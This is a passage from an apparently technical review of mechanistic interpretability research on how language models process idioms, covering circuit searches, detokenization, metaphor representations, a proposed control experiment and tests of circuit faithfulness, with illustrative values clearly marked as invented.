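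Another language model can propose the roles and assign words to them. In experiments by Haklay and colleagues, these roles worked about as well as roles people designed, if the language model also received information about which tokens mattered most in the model under study. The experiments covered names, years and gender bias, but not idioms.

### Searching for several components together

Ranking components one at a time can miss sets that matter only together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found that the effect of changing two heads in GPT-2 small often differed from the sum of their separate effects. Their method searches for a whole set of components by giving each one a setting m between 0 and 1:

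output used = (1 − m) × ordinary output + m × output from the corrupted run

The search adjusts all the settings at once to maximize the effect on the score. A penalty keeps the set small and pushes each m towards 0 or 1, so that each component ends up either in the set or out of it.

On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, the method took under two minutes, and the 10% of heads it chose had an effect of 0.203. Repeatedly adding the best remaining head gave a slightly larger effect at 10% (0.208), but took about six hours to reach 40%. Yan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B, the main model in the study by Oh and colleagues. On one dataset, the jointly chosen 10% of heads had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.28 for the heads that ranked highest individually. On another, the individually ranked heads had the larger effect (0.45 compared with 0.37).

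Oh and colleagues ranked the 20 idiomatic heads individually, and a joint search could show whether they are also the most important set. The search would need a score that compares F with L, to avoid selecting components that only support the model's predictions in general.

The method finds components but not the connections between them, so its result would not be a circuit of the kind ACDC produces. When both heads and MLP neurons could be selected, it also selected almost only neurons, until Yan and colleagues treated each layer's neurons as a single component. Their experiments cover gender bias, factual knowledge and keeping track of variables, but not idioms.

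### Graphs of features

None of these searches explains what an MLP layer does with the words of an idiom once attention has brought them together. Transcoders address that problem. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input h:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

predicted output = W₂z + b₂

The vector z has many more entries than h, but training keeps almost all of them at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and researchers try to work out its meaning from the texts in which it is most active.

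*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is software that connects such features into a graph for a single prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the predicted next words. The software holds the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt, so that changes in the features have a linear effect on later features and it can calculate the connections exactly.

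One graph traces how Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers reversed and amplified the Texas features and strongly activated features for California, the most likely answer changed to "Sacramento", with a probability of 0.30. A researcher could similarly make a graph for "He would kick the bucket because he was so", look for features related to death at "bucket", and switch them off to see whether "old" and "sick" become less likely.

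The software already has transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its graphs explain next-word predictions, so Oh and colleagues' sentences would suit it better than Gomes's.

The main drawback for idioms is that the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same software and describes how it leaves the computation of these patterns out of the graph. The graph can show what passes from "kick" to "bucket", but not why "bucket" attends to "kick", so it would miss augmented reception. The graph would complement the search by Gomes, which covers attention but leaves out the MLP layers. A transcoder also reproduces the MLP output imperfectly, and the graph represents the difference as error nodes, which have no interpretation. If a rare idiom lacks its own feature, most of its processing could end up in those nodes.

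Researchers still label most features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling with GPT-5 mini and produces useful labels on a limited set of tasks. Its method groups similar features without regard to their layers or token positions. For an idiom such as "kick the bucket", this could merge a feature at "kick" that represents the literal action with a similar one at "bucket" that is part of the figurative reading.

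No attribution graph for an idiom appears to have been published. The closest result is a single feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, a larger relative of the model that Gomes studied. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models, its automatically generated label is "idiomatic phrases". According to a second automatic description, the feature is active on expressions such as "bite the bullet" and "short end of the stick".

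If the label is right, the larger model represents a property that many idioms share. This would be consistent with the query-key products, because a model can have a general idiom direction in its residual stream even if that direction does not affect where head (2,0) attends. But the label only describes the texts in which the feature is active, and the feature could respond to any familiar fixed phrase. Measuring the feature's activity on phrases such as "salt and pepper" would test the label, and switching the feature off while measuring F and L would show whether it affects the figurative reading.

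## Telling idiom processing from ordinary phrase assembly

An idiom such as "kick the bucket" is also a familiar group of tokens, like a name or a long word that the tokenizer has split. If the same early heads and MLP layers assemble all such groups, the idiom experiments have found a general mechanism that also handles idioms, even though the term "idiom circuit" implies components that treat idioms differently from other phrases. Oh and colleagues describe the early components as specifically essential for idioms, but they also conclude that the early layers perform detokenization, which models need for almost any text.

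### How a model reassembles a word

Detokenization is the process in which a model's early layers combine several tokens into one representation of a word or phrase. Models need it because tokenizers divide text by statistical rules that ignore meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current and nearby tokens from the hidden state at one position. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words with several tokens, but not at other positions. It fell both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. The model may be overwriting the separate tokens with a representation of the whole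 name or word, although a linear probe can also fail because the information has changed form.

Feucht and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other groups with this pattern, scoring each group by how far the probes' probability for the right tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. For Llama 3 8B, the results included literal phrases such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". This suggests that models also assemble phrases whose meaning follows from their words. However, the search was unreliable. It missed nearly all the multi-token words in the text, and no independent list exists of the phrases a model treats as units. The paper mentions "break a leg" as a reason for the research but does not test idioms.

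Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that start the process. They calculated from GPT-2's weights alone how strongly each head in the first layer draws one token's attention to another, regardless of their positions:

affinity(i, j) = eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the σ terms come from the normalisation before the attention layer. For the current token "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" highest among all 50,257 tokens, and together they form "sapiens". For "Jackson", the head's top five tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

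Head 7's affinities also predicted which pairs of tokens are frequent in a large collection of web text, with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calculation does not depend on whether a pair's meaning is predictable, so a head of this kind could respond to "swimming pool" as readily as to an idiom. But the analysis covers only adjacent tokens, and "kick" and "bucket" have a word between them. Kamoda and colleagues also do not explain what switches the mechanism off for tokens that are already complete words.

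### Patching split words

The most direct causal evidence comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They artificially split English words that the tokenizer keeps whole, then compared the model's vector for the pieces with its vector for the intact word. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors at layer 30 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. "Po" and "or" reach 0.91 with "poor", while "err" and "or" reach only 0.48 with "error".

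These two words end in the same token, so any difference between them at "or" must come from the earlier token through attention. Busigin and Pinter patched outputs from the successful word into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word:

gap closed = (patched similarity − similarity before patching) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity before patching)

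Over 6,409 such pairs, patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. Other pairs shared their first token, as "folder" and "food" do when split after "fo". For these pairs, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first token to the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

Words split into more pieces need more layers. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole hidden state at the last piece and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap, which was layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. This layer also depended on how far the differing piece was from the last one. In three-piece words, it was layer 5 when the first piece differed and layer 3 when only the middle one did.

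They also ran a control that the idiom studies lack, applying the layer 1 attention patch to ordinary two-word sequences with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". An ordinary sequence has no intact single-token version, so they measured similarity to the successful run's own late hidden state. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words. Assembling a split word therefore involves much more than the usual exchange of information between neighbouring words. However, the control does not separate familiar phrases from unfamiliar ones, so it does not show whether "swimming pool" or an idiom would behave more like a split word or an ordinary sequence.

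### Comparing the depths

Gemma 2 2B, the model that Gomes studied, is one of the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which allows a rough comparison:

| Input to Gemma 2 2B | Measure | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Word split into two tokens | patching closes 80% of the gap | 2 |
| Word split into three tokens | patching closes 80% of the gap | 4 |
| Word split into four tokens | patching closes 80% of the gap | 5 |
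| "Rocket science" | idiom's advantage in similarity stops growing | 4 |
| Seven idioms whose key words span three tokens | idiom's advantage in similarity stops growing | 4 or 5 |

The depths for three tokens nearly match, but the measures differ. A patch can succeed as soon as the hidden state contains the information later layers use, while Gomes's measure requires the figurative meaning itself to appear. "Rocket science" takes two layers longer than a two-piece word. That could be a real difference, a result of the different measures, or an effect of the idiom's poor replacement words.

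The knockout results also match in depth. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing the layer 1 MLP output at the last piece lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, while zeroing the output beyond layer 3 has almost no effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, Oh and colleagues also found the effects on idioms in layers 0 to 3. However, any process that combines nearby tokens is likely to start in the early layers, so a match in depth is weak evidence that two processes use the same components.

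### The case for a shared mechanism

Besides occurring at similar depths, both processes appear to begin with attention and continue in the MLP layers, and both produce their result at the last token. They also address the same problem, since the meaning of "patrolling" is no easier to infer from "pat" and "rolling" than dying is from "kick" and "bucket". A model that already has to learn thousands of such combinations would not need a separate mechanism for idioms.

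Failures of idiom processing and ordinary assembly also look alike. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 7B predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were starting "draft" or "diet". The model had fallen back on the last token's separate meaning. If an idiom knockout raises the literal score, the same fallback could be the cause, rather than the loss of a component that suppressed the literal reading.

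A shared mechanism would also fit the theory that people store phrases because they use them often. As *Everyone Was Right* (2026) explains, the linguists Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg have proposed that frequent phrases can be stored whole even when their meaning is fully predictable. They have also argued that a phrase can become idiosyncratic only after speakers have stored it. On this view, an idiom is a stored phrase whose meaning has drifted, and early layers should process it like any other frequent phrase.

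### The case for something specific to idioms

Unlike a word split into several tokens, an idiom can also be read literally. A model doesn't need to recover "po" and "or" from "poor", but it must keep "kick" and "bucket" available in case the sentence is about a real bucket. If the last token of an idiom lost the information about its individual words, as happens with names, the model would have to get the literal reading from the earlier tokens to make its prediction. Running the probes from Feucht and colleagues at "bucket" in "kick the bucket" and at "ball" in "kick the ball" would show whether idioms lose this information.

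The middle tokens may also behave differently in idioms than in split words. In split words, they pass on information from the first piece. Corrupting the middle of three-piece words lowered canonicity by up to 9%, and corrupting all the middle positions of five-piece words lowered it by up to 21%. Gomes found processing at a middle token for only one of eight idioms. However, the search tested connections one by one, so it could have missed a relay spread over several heads, each contributing little.

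The paraphrase controls of Oh and colleagues remain the main direct evidence for idiom specificity. However, neither "die" nor "kick the container" is a familiar multiword phrase, so these controls do not show that idioms differ from other stored phrases.

An intermediate account is also possible, in which general heads bring together the tokens of any familiar phrase and the MLP layers then add content specific to each phrase. The "Idiom Heads" would then be misnamed, but the model would still store information about each idiom.

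### Idioms that the model has not memorized

If models store idioms as units, they should fail on idioms they have not memorized. *Memorization or Reasoning?* tested this with MIDAS, a dataset of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Models chose each idiom's meaning from five options, and an answer counted only if it was correct in three different orderings of the options, which random guessing would achieve less than 1% of the time. As with IDIOMEM, a model counted as having memorized an idiom if it could supply the last word.

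| Model, English idioms | Memorized | Not memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 86.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 90.4% |

Accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points higher on memorized idioms than on the others in every language and model. But accuracy on the others was still far above chance, so models must have another way to find the meaning. Results were better when an example sentence was given, and also with a version of Qwen trained to reason at length before answering. The study concludes that models combine memory with reasoning.

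The test does not fully separate the two. A model may know what an idiom means without reproducing its exact wording, and it can sometimes eliminate the wrong options. Memorized idioms are probably also more common. Still, the results are a reason to trace the two groups separately. If early assembly depends on having stored the phrase, knocking out early layers should remove the figurative reading of memorized idioms, while the meaning of the others should depend more on context and later layers. Gomes tested only common idioms, so those circuits may not apply to rare ones.

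### Metaphor and a general figurative direction

Metaphor helps separate figurative meaning from stored phrases, because people can understand metaphors they have never seen before. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked models to label short sentences as literal or metaphoric, and patched hidden states between pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". In Llama 3.1 8B, the patches had the largest effects at the word that differed, at the end of the sentence (the full stop and the token before it), and at the final token of the prompt. At the full stop, the effect peaked in layer 11 of 32.

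This is later than the layers that assemble words and closer to the result from Oh and colleagues, who found that patching at "because", the token directly after the idiom, had its effect mainly in layers 4 to 10 of 16. In both experiments, the model may be collecting the meaning of a phrase at the first token after it. But the full stop is also a natural place to collect what the labelling task requires, so the shared location does not show that the mechanism is the same.

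Li and colleagues next looked for a small part of the hidden state that separates metaphorical from literal uses. Their method learns a matrix R whose columns span a subspace of 16 or 32 dimensions, then replaces only the part of the hidden state h that lies in it:

h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

Here μ is the average hidden state for the intended label. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace trained on all eight domains of meaning, such as temperature and taste, worked better than subspaces trained on single domains. For metaphors of depth, it changed the label 91% of the time, compared with 34% for the single-domain subspace. More training data explains part of the advantage, but in a control on Gemma 2 9B with equal amounts of data, the general subspace did at least as well in six of the eight domains.

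Across seven models, this intervention corrected between 45% and 91% of wrong labels. It had less effect when the models explained a word in their own words, turning 12% to 47% of literal explanations metaphorical. In one example, the explanation of "icy" in "icy pavement" changed from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". The models therefore have a fairly general representation of metaphor that affects their output, although part of it may be specific to the labelling task.

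Idioms may share some of this representation. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of four kinds of figurative language by subtracting the average hidden state for literal sentences from the average for figurative ones. When they added the English idiom direction to the hidden states of a prompt asking Qwen3 8B to continue an image caption, the share of English continuations that contained an idiom rose from 5.2% to 19.4%.

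Directions taken from one language also worked in others. They raised the share of texts with the intended kind of figurative language from 12.1% to 20.4% over 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and category. The average gain was 17.2 points for metaphor, 5.6 for idioms, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Liu and colleagues then split each language's direction into a part shared with the other languages and a remainder. The average of the other languages' directions worked at least as well as the language's own in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, while the remainder worked less well in all 24.

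A direction computed from Spanish idioms cannot contain the meaning of a particular English idiom, so it must encode something more general. It may not encode idiomaticity, since directions computed from other figurative categories also increased the intended kind of language. The directions may also partly reflect genre because most of the literal examples were image captions, though average gains remained positive with other literal examples.

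These results support a general figurative representation, but they concern labelling and writing and do not show that the early idiom heads use that representation. A direct test would swap the metaphor subspace at "because" in "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the probabilities of "old" and "angry" changed in opposite directions, that would show that idioms and metaphors share a later stage, whatever mechanism first assembles the idiom.

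### A control with four kinds of phrase

No study has yet run idioms and equally familiar literal phrases through the same patching experiment. Such an experiment needs four conditions, which differ in familiarity, in whether the meaning follows from the words, and in whether a second reading is plausible:

| Condition | Familiar? | Predictable meaning? | Second reading? | Two nouns, with a swap | Verb phrase, with a swap |
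|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | yes | no | yes | gold mine / zinc mine | spill the beans / drop the beans |
| Opaque phrase | yes | no | hardly | pork barrel / lamb barrel | foot the bill / fold the bill |
| Frequent literal phrase | yes | yes | no | swimming pool / skating pool | answer the phone / polish the phone |
| New phrase | no | yes | no | carrot shelf / onion shelf | polish the ladder / scrub the ladder |

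The opaque condition consists mainly of compounds such as "pork barrel" (government spending that benefits a politician's own district). Several of these appear in *Characterizing Idioms* (2021), which lists both verb phrases and noun pairs. More could come from the English and Portuguese compounds that He studied, which range from literal to idiomatic.

*Human Associations Help to Detect Conventionalized Multiword Expressions* (2017) describes a useful criterion for the literal condition. The words of a conventional phrase such as "weather forecast" occur together more often than chance predicts, and the phrase becomes much rarer when a near-synonym replaces one of them. The phrase's meaning can still be fully compositional.

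Researchers would match phrases within each word pattern to avoid comparing a two-token compound with a three-token verb phrase. Liu and Neubig found that models' compositionality scores depended strongly on phrase length while people's ratings did not, so a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in idiomaticity. The three familiar conditions need similar phrase frequencies, and the individual words in the new phrases need to be as common as those in the familiar ones. Frequency counts for idioms should separate figurative from literal uses where possible, because "gold mine" often refers to an actual mine.

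The procedure could then follow the control that Busigin and Pinter used for ordinary word pairs:

1. Run the model on each phrase and its swap, in the same neutral sentence frame. Both have the same last word, so differences at that position come from earlier tokens.
2. In one layer at a time, patch the attention output at the last word from the original phrase into the swapped one. Repeat this separately for the MLP outputs.
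3. Compute the share of the gap closed, using the original phrase's own late hidden state as the target. This score needs no figurative meaning, so it works in all four conditions.
4. Exclude pairs whose late hidden states barely differ, since dividing by a tiny gap makes the score unstable.
5. Include artificially split words as a positive control.

Four hypotheses predict different patterns. The percentages below are invented. For comparison, Busigin and Pinter found about 51% for split words and 6% for ordinary pairs.

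| What the early components do | Idioms | Opaque phrases | Frequent literal phrases | New phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine any neighbouring words | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Assemble familiar phrases | 45% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Retrieve unpredictable meanings | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| Process idioms specifically | 45% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Real results will probably be less tidy, since familiarity and predictability are matters of degree. A regression over all the phrases could estimate the contribution of each property:

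gap closed = a + b₁ log(frequency) + b₂ (opacity) + b₃ (second reading)

Opacity here means how little a phrase's words reveal about its meaning, as rated by people. A large b₁ would suggest that the model assembles familiar phrases, a large b₂ that it retrieves unpredictable meanings, and a large b₃ that it uses a process needed only for phrases with two readings. Raters often disagree about opacity, so the estimate of b₂ is likely to be too small, and the experiment would need many raters for each phrase.

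Equal scores would not prove that the same heads produce them. Researchers could test this by selecting heads on half of the examples and knocking them out on the other half, as Huang does, and also applying the knockout to the other three conditions. If the mechanism is shared, the knockout should impair frequent literal phrases and split words about as much as the remaining idioms, whereas an idiom-specific mechanism should lead to damage mainly in those idioms.

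Comparing models that encode position differently offers a further test. Llama and Gemma use rotary encoding, which represents relative distances between tokens. In the six such models that Busigin and Pinter tested, two-piece words reached the 80% threshold by layer 3. GPT-2 instead learns a vector for each absolute position, and its two largest versions needed 7 layers for two-piece words and 13 or 14 for three-piece words. If idioms depend on the same mechanism, their figurative meaning should also form much later in GPT-2 than in Llama or Gemma. If it still forms in GPT-2's first few layers, the model must process idioms through a faster mechanism than the one it uses for split words.

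## Judging whether a circuit claim holds

Finding attention heads that affect how a model processes an idiom is easier than showing that they explain the processing. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's score when the experimenter replaces everything outside it with outputs from the corrupted sentence:

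faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full score − corrupted score)

For "a piece of cake", Gomes's similarity scores are about 0.60 for the idiom and at most 0.45 for the corrupted versions. With these two values and invented circuit scores, the formula gives:

| Circuit score | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 / 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 1.20 |

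Dividing 0.57 by 0.60 to get 95% would exaggerate the circuit's success, because even the corrupted sentence reaches 75% on this measure. A faithfulness of 1.20 means that the circuit leaves out components that work against the figurative reading, and it is not better than a faithfulness of 1. When choosing thresholds, Gomes recorded the similarity remaining after each search, so calculating faithfulness for the single-swap circuits should take little extra work.

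A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, an experimenter removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that both scores fall equally. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, so each component must matter at least when some of the others are missing. In the invented example below, heads A and B both copy information about "piece" to "cake":

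| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| A and B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The circuit with only A has a faithfulness of 0.93, but it is incomplete. Removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0.46, while the full model without A still scores 0.59 because it has B. In the circuit with both heads, removing B lowers the score by only 0.01 when A is present but by 0.13 when A has been removed, so B belongs in the circuit.

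Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the circuit's size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots the scores as a curve. The area under the curve rewards methods that find helpful components, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full model. The second measure would suit Gomes, who keeps components that work against the idiom. The benchmark covers Gemma 2 2B but has no idiom task.

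### Four tests of the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four tests, depending on the input sentence and on which components the experimenter replaces. The idiom studies used three of them:

| Input | Components replaced | Result if the claim holds | Closest idiom experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | the circuit | figurative reading disappears | Oh and colleagues' knockouts |
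| Literal or corrupted sentence | the circuit, with outputs from the idiom | figurative reading appears | Oh and colleagues' insertion test |
| Idiom | everything else, with outputs from the corrupted sentence | figurative reading remains | Gomes's search, for attention only |
| Literal or corrupted sentence | everything else, with outputs from the idiom | figurative reading stays absent | none |

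The last test would reveal components missing from the circuit. If the figurative reading appears even though the circuit's outputs still come from the literal sentence, other parts of the model can produce that reading without the circuit.

The insertion test is weaker evidence of a complete circuit than it seems. Miller and colleagues point out that information inserted this way can flow through connections outside the circuit. So the heads and MLP layers that Oh and colleagues inserted may depend on many components they didn't list to change the next word.

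### Replacement values that the model never produces

A circuit test combines outputs from two runs, so one head at "cake" may carry information about "piece" while all the others carry information about "slice". No real sentence would produce this combination, and later layers may respond to it instead of to the missing information. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions could push the model outside its normal range.

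A circuit claim is suspect if the result depends on the replacement value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons when it replaced them with zeros and when it replaced them with values from other inputs. For idioms, researchers could compare the results of using averages as replacements with the results of using outputs from two different swaps. They could also check whether the patched vectors are about as long, and about as close to their neighbours, as vectors from ordinary text.

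Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny, hand-built transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that information with zeros breaks the model, but replacing it with the same information from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

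### Other components taking over

In self-repair, other components change their output after a knockout and make up for part of the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. This differs from the redundancy in the example above, where B was already supplying the information before the knockout.

To tell whether head B compensates for the removal of head A or was already redundant, an experimenter can remove A while holding B at its original output. Suppose removing A lowers F from 0.40 to 0.36 when B can change, but to 0.22 when B is held fixed (invented values). B's change then made up for 0.14 of the loss. If holding B fixed makes no difference but removing both heads does, B was redundant from the start. Holding every later head fixed would not work here, because an early head at "bucket" can affect the final "so" only through later attention.

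Self-repair could also make the two idiom studies appear to disagree. In Llama 3.2 1B, 14 layers follow layer 1 and could compensate for a lost head before the model predicts the next word. Gomes measures similarity at layer 4 or 5, before most of those layers could compensate. The same head could therefore look important by Gomes's score and unimportant by Oh and colleagues' score.

### Several circuits passing the same test

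Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks had fewer. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so these counts do not carry over to them. The experiment still shows that perfect faithfulness is not enough to identify a unique mechanism.

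Different circuits in language models sometimes perform the same computation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only word frequency, the connections shared by most of their circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that circuits found through different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two circuits for an idiom therefore has to test each on the sentences used to find the other.

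Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out unstable components also worked well in a competition based on MIB. Gomes's merged circuits instead include every connection that at least one swap revealed. Listing how many swaps revealed each connection would let readers apply either rule.

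The test also has to run the circuit that the claim describes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test of Gomes's circuits should therefore keep only the query, key and value connections that the search found.

### Results that change with the sample or the method

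The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes the sentence about Mary and John, originally scored 87% for faithfulness. Miller and colleagues remeasured it, varying whether they replaced components or connections, which values they inserted, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Even with one method, scores for individual sentences varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

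The order of averaging also matters. In this invented example, the circuit recovers most of a large gap for one idiom and overshoots a tiny gap for another:

| Idiom | Full minus corrupted | Circuit minus corrupted | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a piece of cake | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| rocket science | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.40 |

Averaging the two faithfulness scores gives 1.40, but dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 0.91. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extreme scores usually come from dividing by a small difference, and they consider such scores largely harmless. Miller and colleagues were more worried, because their circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Subtracting the model's difference from the circuit's for each idiom (here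 −0.04 and +0.02) would show whether an extreme score reflects a small divisor or a large mismatch between circuit and model.

The circuit that a search finds can change when the input sentences change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on resampled data in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average index was 0.56, and the Llama circuits varied more than those of GPT-2. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In one case, the resulting circuit had an index of only 0.086 with the typical circuit, although each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs.

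They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two lists of 20 heads would have to share about 18 on average. The bootstrap that Oh and colleagues ran could also show how often each head stays in the top 20. Méloux and colleagues tested gradient-based searches on names, years and verb agreement, so idiom circuits could be more or less stable than the ones they found.

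Circuits can also vary with the sentence frame. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a verb-agreement task. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence frame, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. Méloux and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, possibly because they averaged over many prompts before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between frames. Oh and colleagues used only one frame, so their results don't show whether idiom circuits differ between frames or largely overlap.

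### Testing on the idioms that produced the circuit

Neither idiom study describes a test on idioms that weren't used to select the heads, so chance may have inflated the measured effects. Such a test needs different idioms, not just different sentences, because "He kicked the bucket" and "She kicked the bucket" differ only in the pronoun.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) has a useful measure of how well a circuit transfers to another task, which divides the circuit's faithfulness on that task by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit. With invented values, if a circuit found on one group of idioms scores 0.60 on new idioms, and a circuit found on the new idioms scores 0.80 on held-out sentences containing them, the ratio is 0.75.

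Some of this loss would occur even between two samples of the same kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the normal variation by resampling and counts a transfer as failed only if the loss exceeds it. Circuits from two halves of the same data had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of 5% of the connections. Seven pairs of circuits failed to transfer in either direction despite an overlap of 0.30 to 0.48, so even substantial overlap does not establish a shared mechanism.

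Other languages would provide a harder test. *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes accepting a circuit only if interventions on it have sufficiently large effects in the same direction across versions that preserve the meaning. The relationship between the circuit's internal states and the score must also stay the same. For "kick the bucket", one version could be the German "ins Gras beißen", literally "bite into the grass", which also means "die".

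Finding the same heads in two languages is not enough to show that the languages share a circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B uses mostly the same heads and MLP layers across languages, yet the circuits for individual prompts still group by language. The shared components seem to carry signals specific to each language.

### Comparing the Llama and Gemma studies

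| | Oh and colleagues | Gomes |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Idioms | 245 with plausible literal readings | 8 common ones |
| Score | probabilities of figurative and literal next words | similarity to a meaning sentence at layer 4 or 5 |
| Where they intervene | the whole idiom span, and "because" in separate tests | each token of the idiom separately |
| What they replace | entire outputs of heads and layers | only what attention moves between tokens |
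| Replacement | average over idioms, or outputs from another sentence | outputs from a sentence with one word swapped |
| Meaning of "idiom head" | its knockout lowers F and raises L on average | it has large effects in the circuits of several idioms |

Both studies locate most of the important attention in the early layers and find a limited number of heads that matter for more than one idiom. Gomes learned of the Llama study only after finishing the work on Gemma, so the two results are largely independent.

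Both lists include head 5 in layer 1, but the shared number is not evidence that the two heads correspond. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and renumbering them would not change the model's output. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) has to learn a mapping between models before it can transfer importance scores from one to the other. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares what the important heads attend to in different languages, but only within each model, so it avoids matching heads across models.

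Several apparent disagreements come from the methods:

- **The word after the idiom.** Oh and colleagues emphasise "because", while Gomes finds nearly all the processing at the idiom's last token, where the test sentences end.
- **Suppression of the literal reading.** Only Oh and colleagues describe it, but Gomes's score has no separate measure of the literal reading.
- **General or specific heads.** Oh and colleagues look for heads that matter across idioms, while Gomes stresses that each idiom has its own query-key direction. One head can do both.

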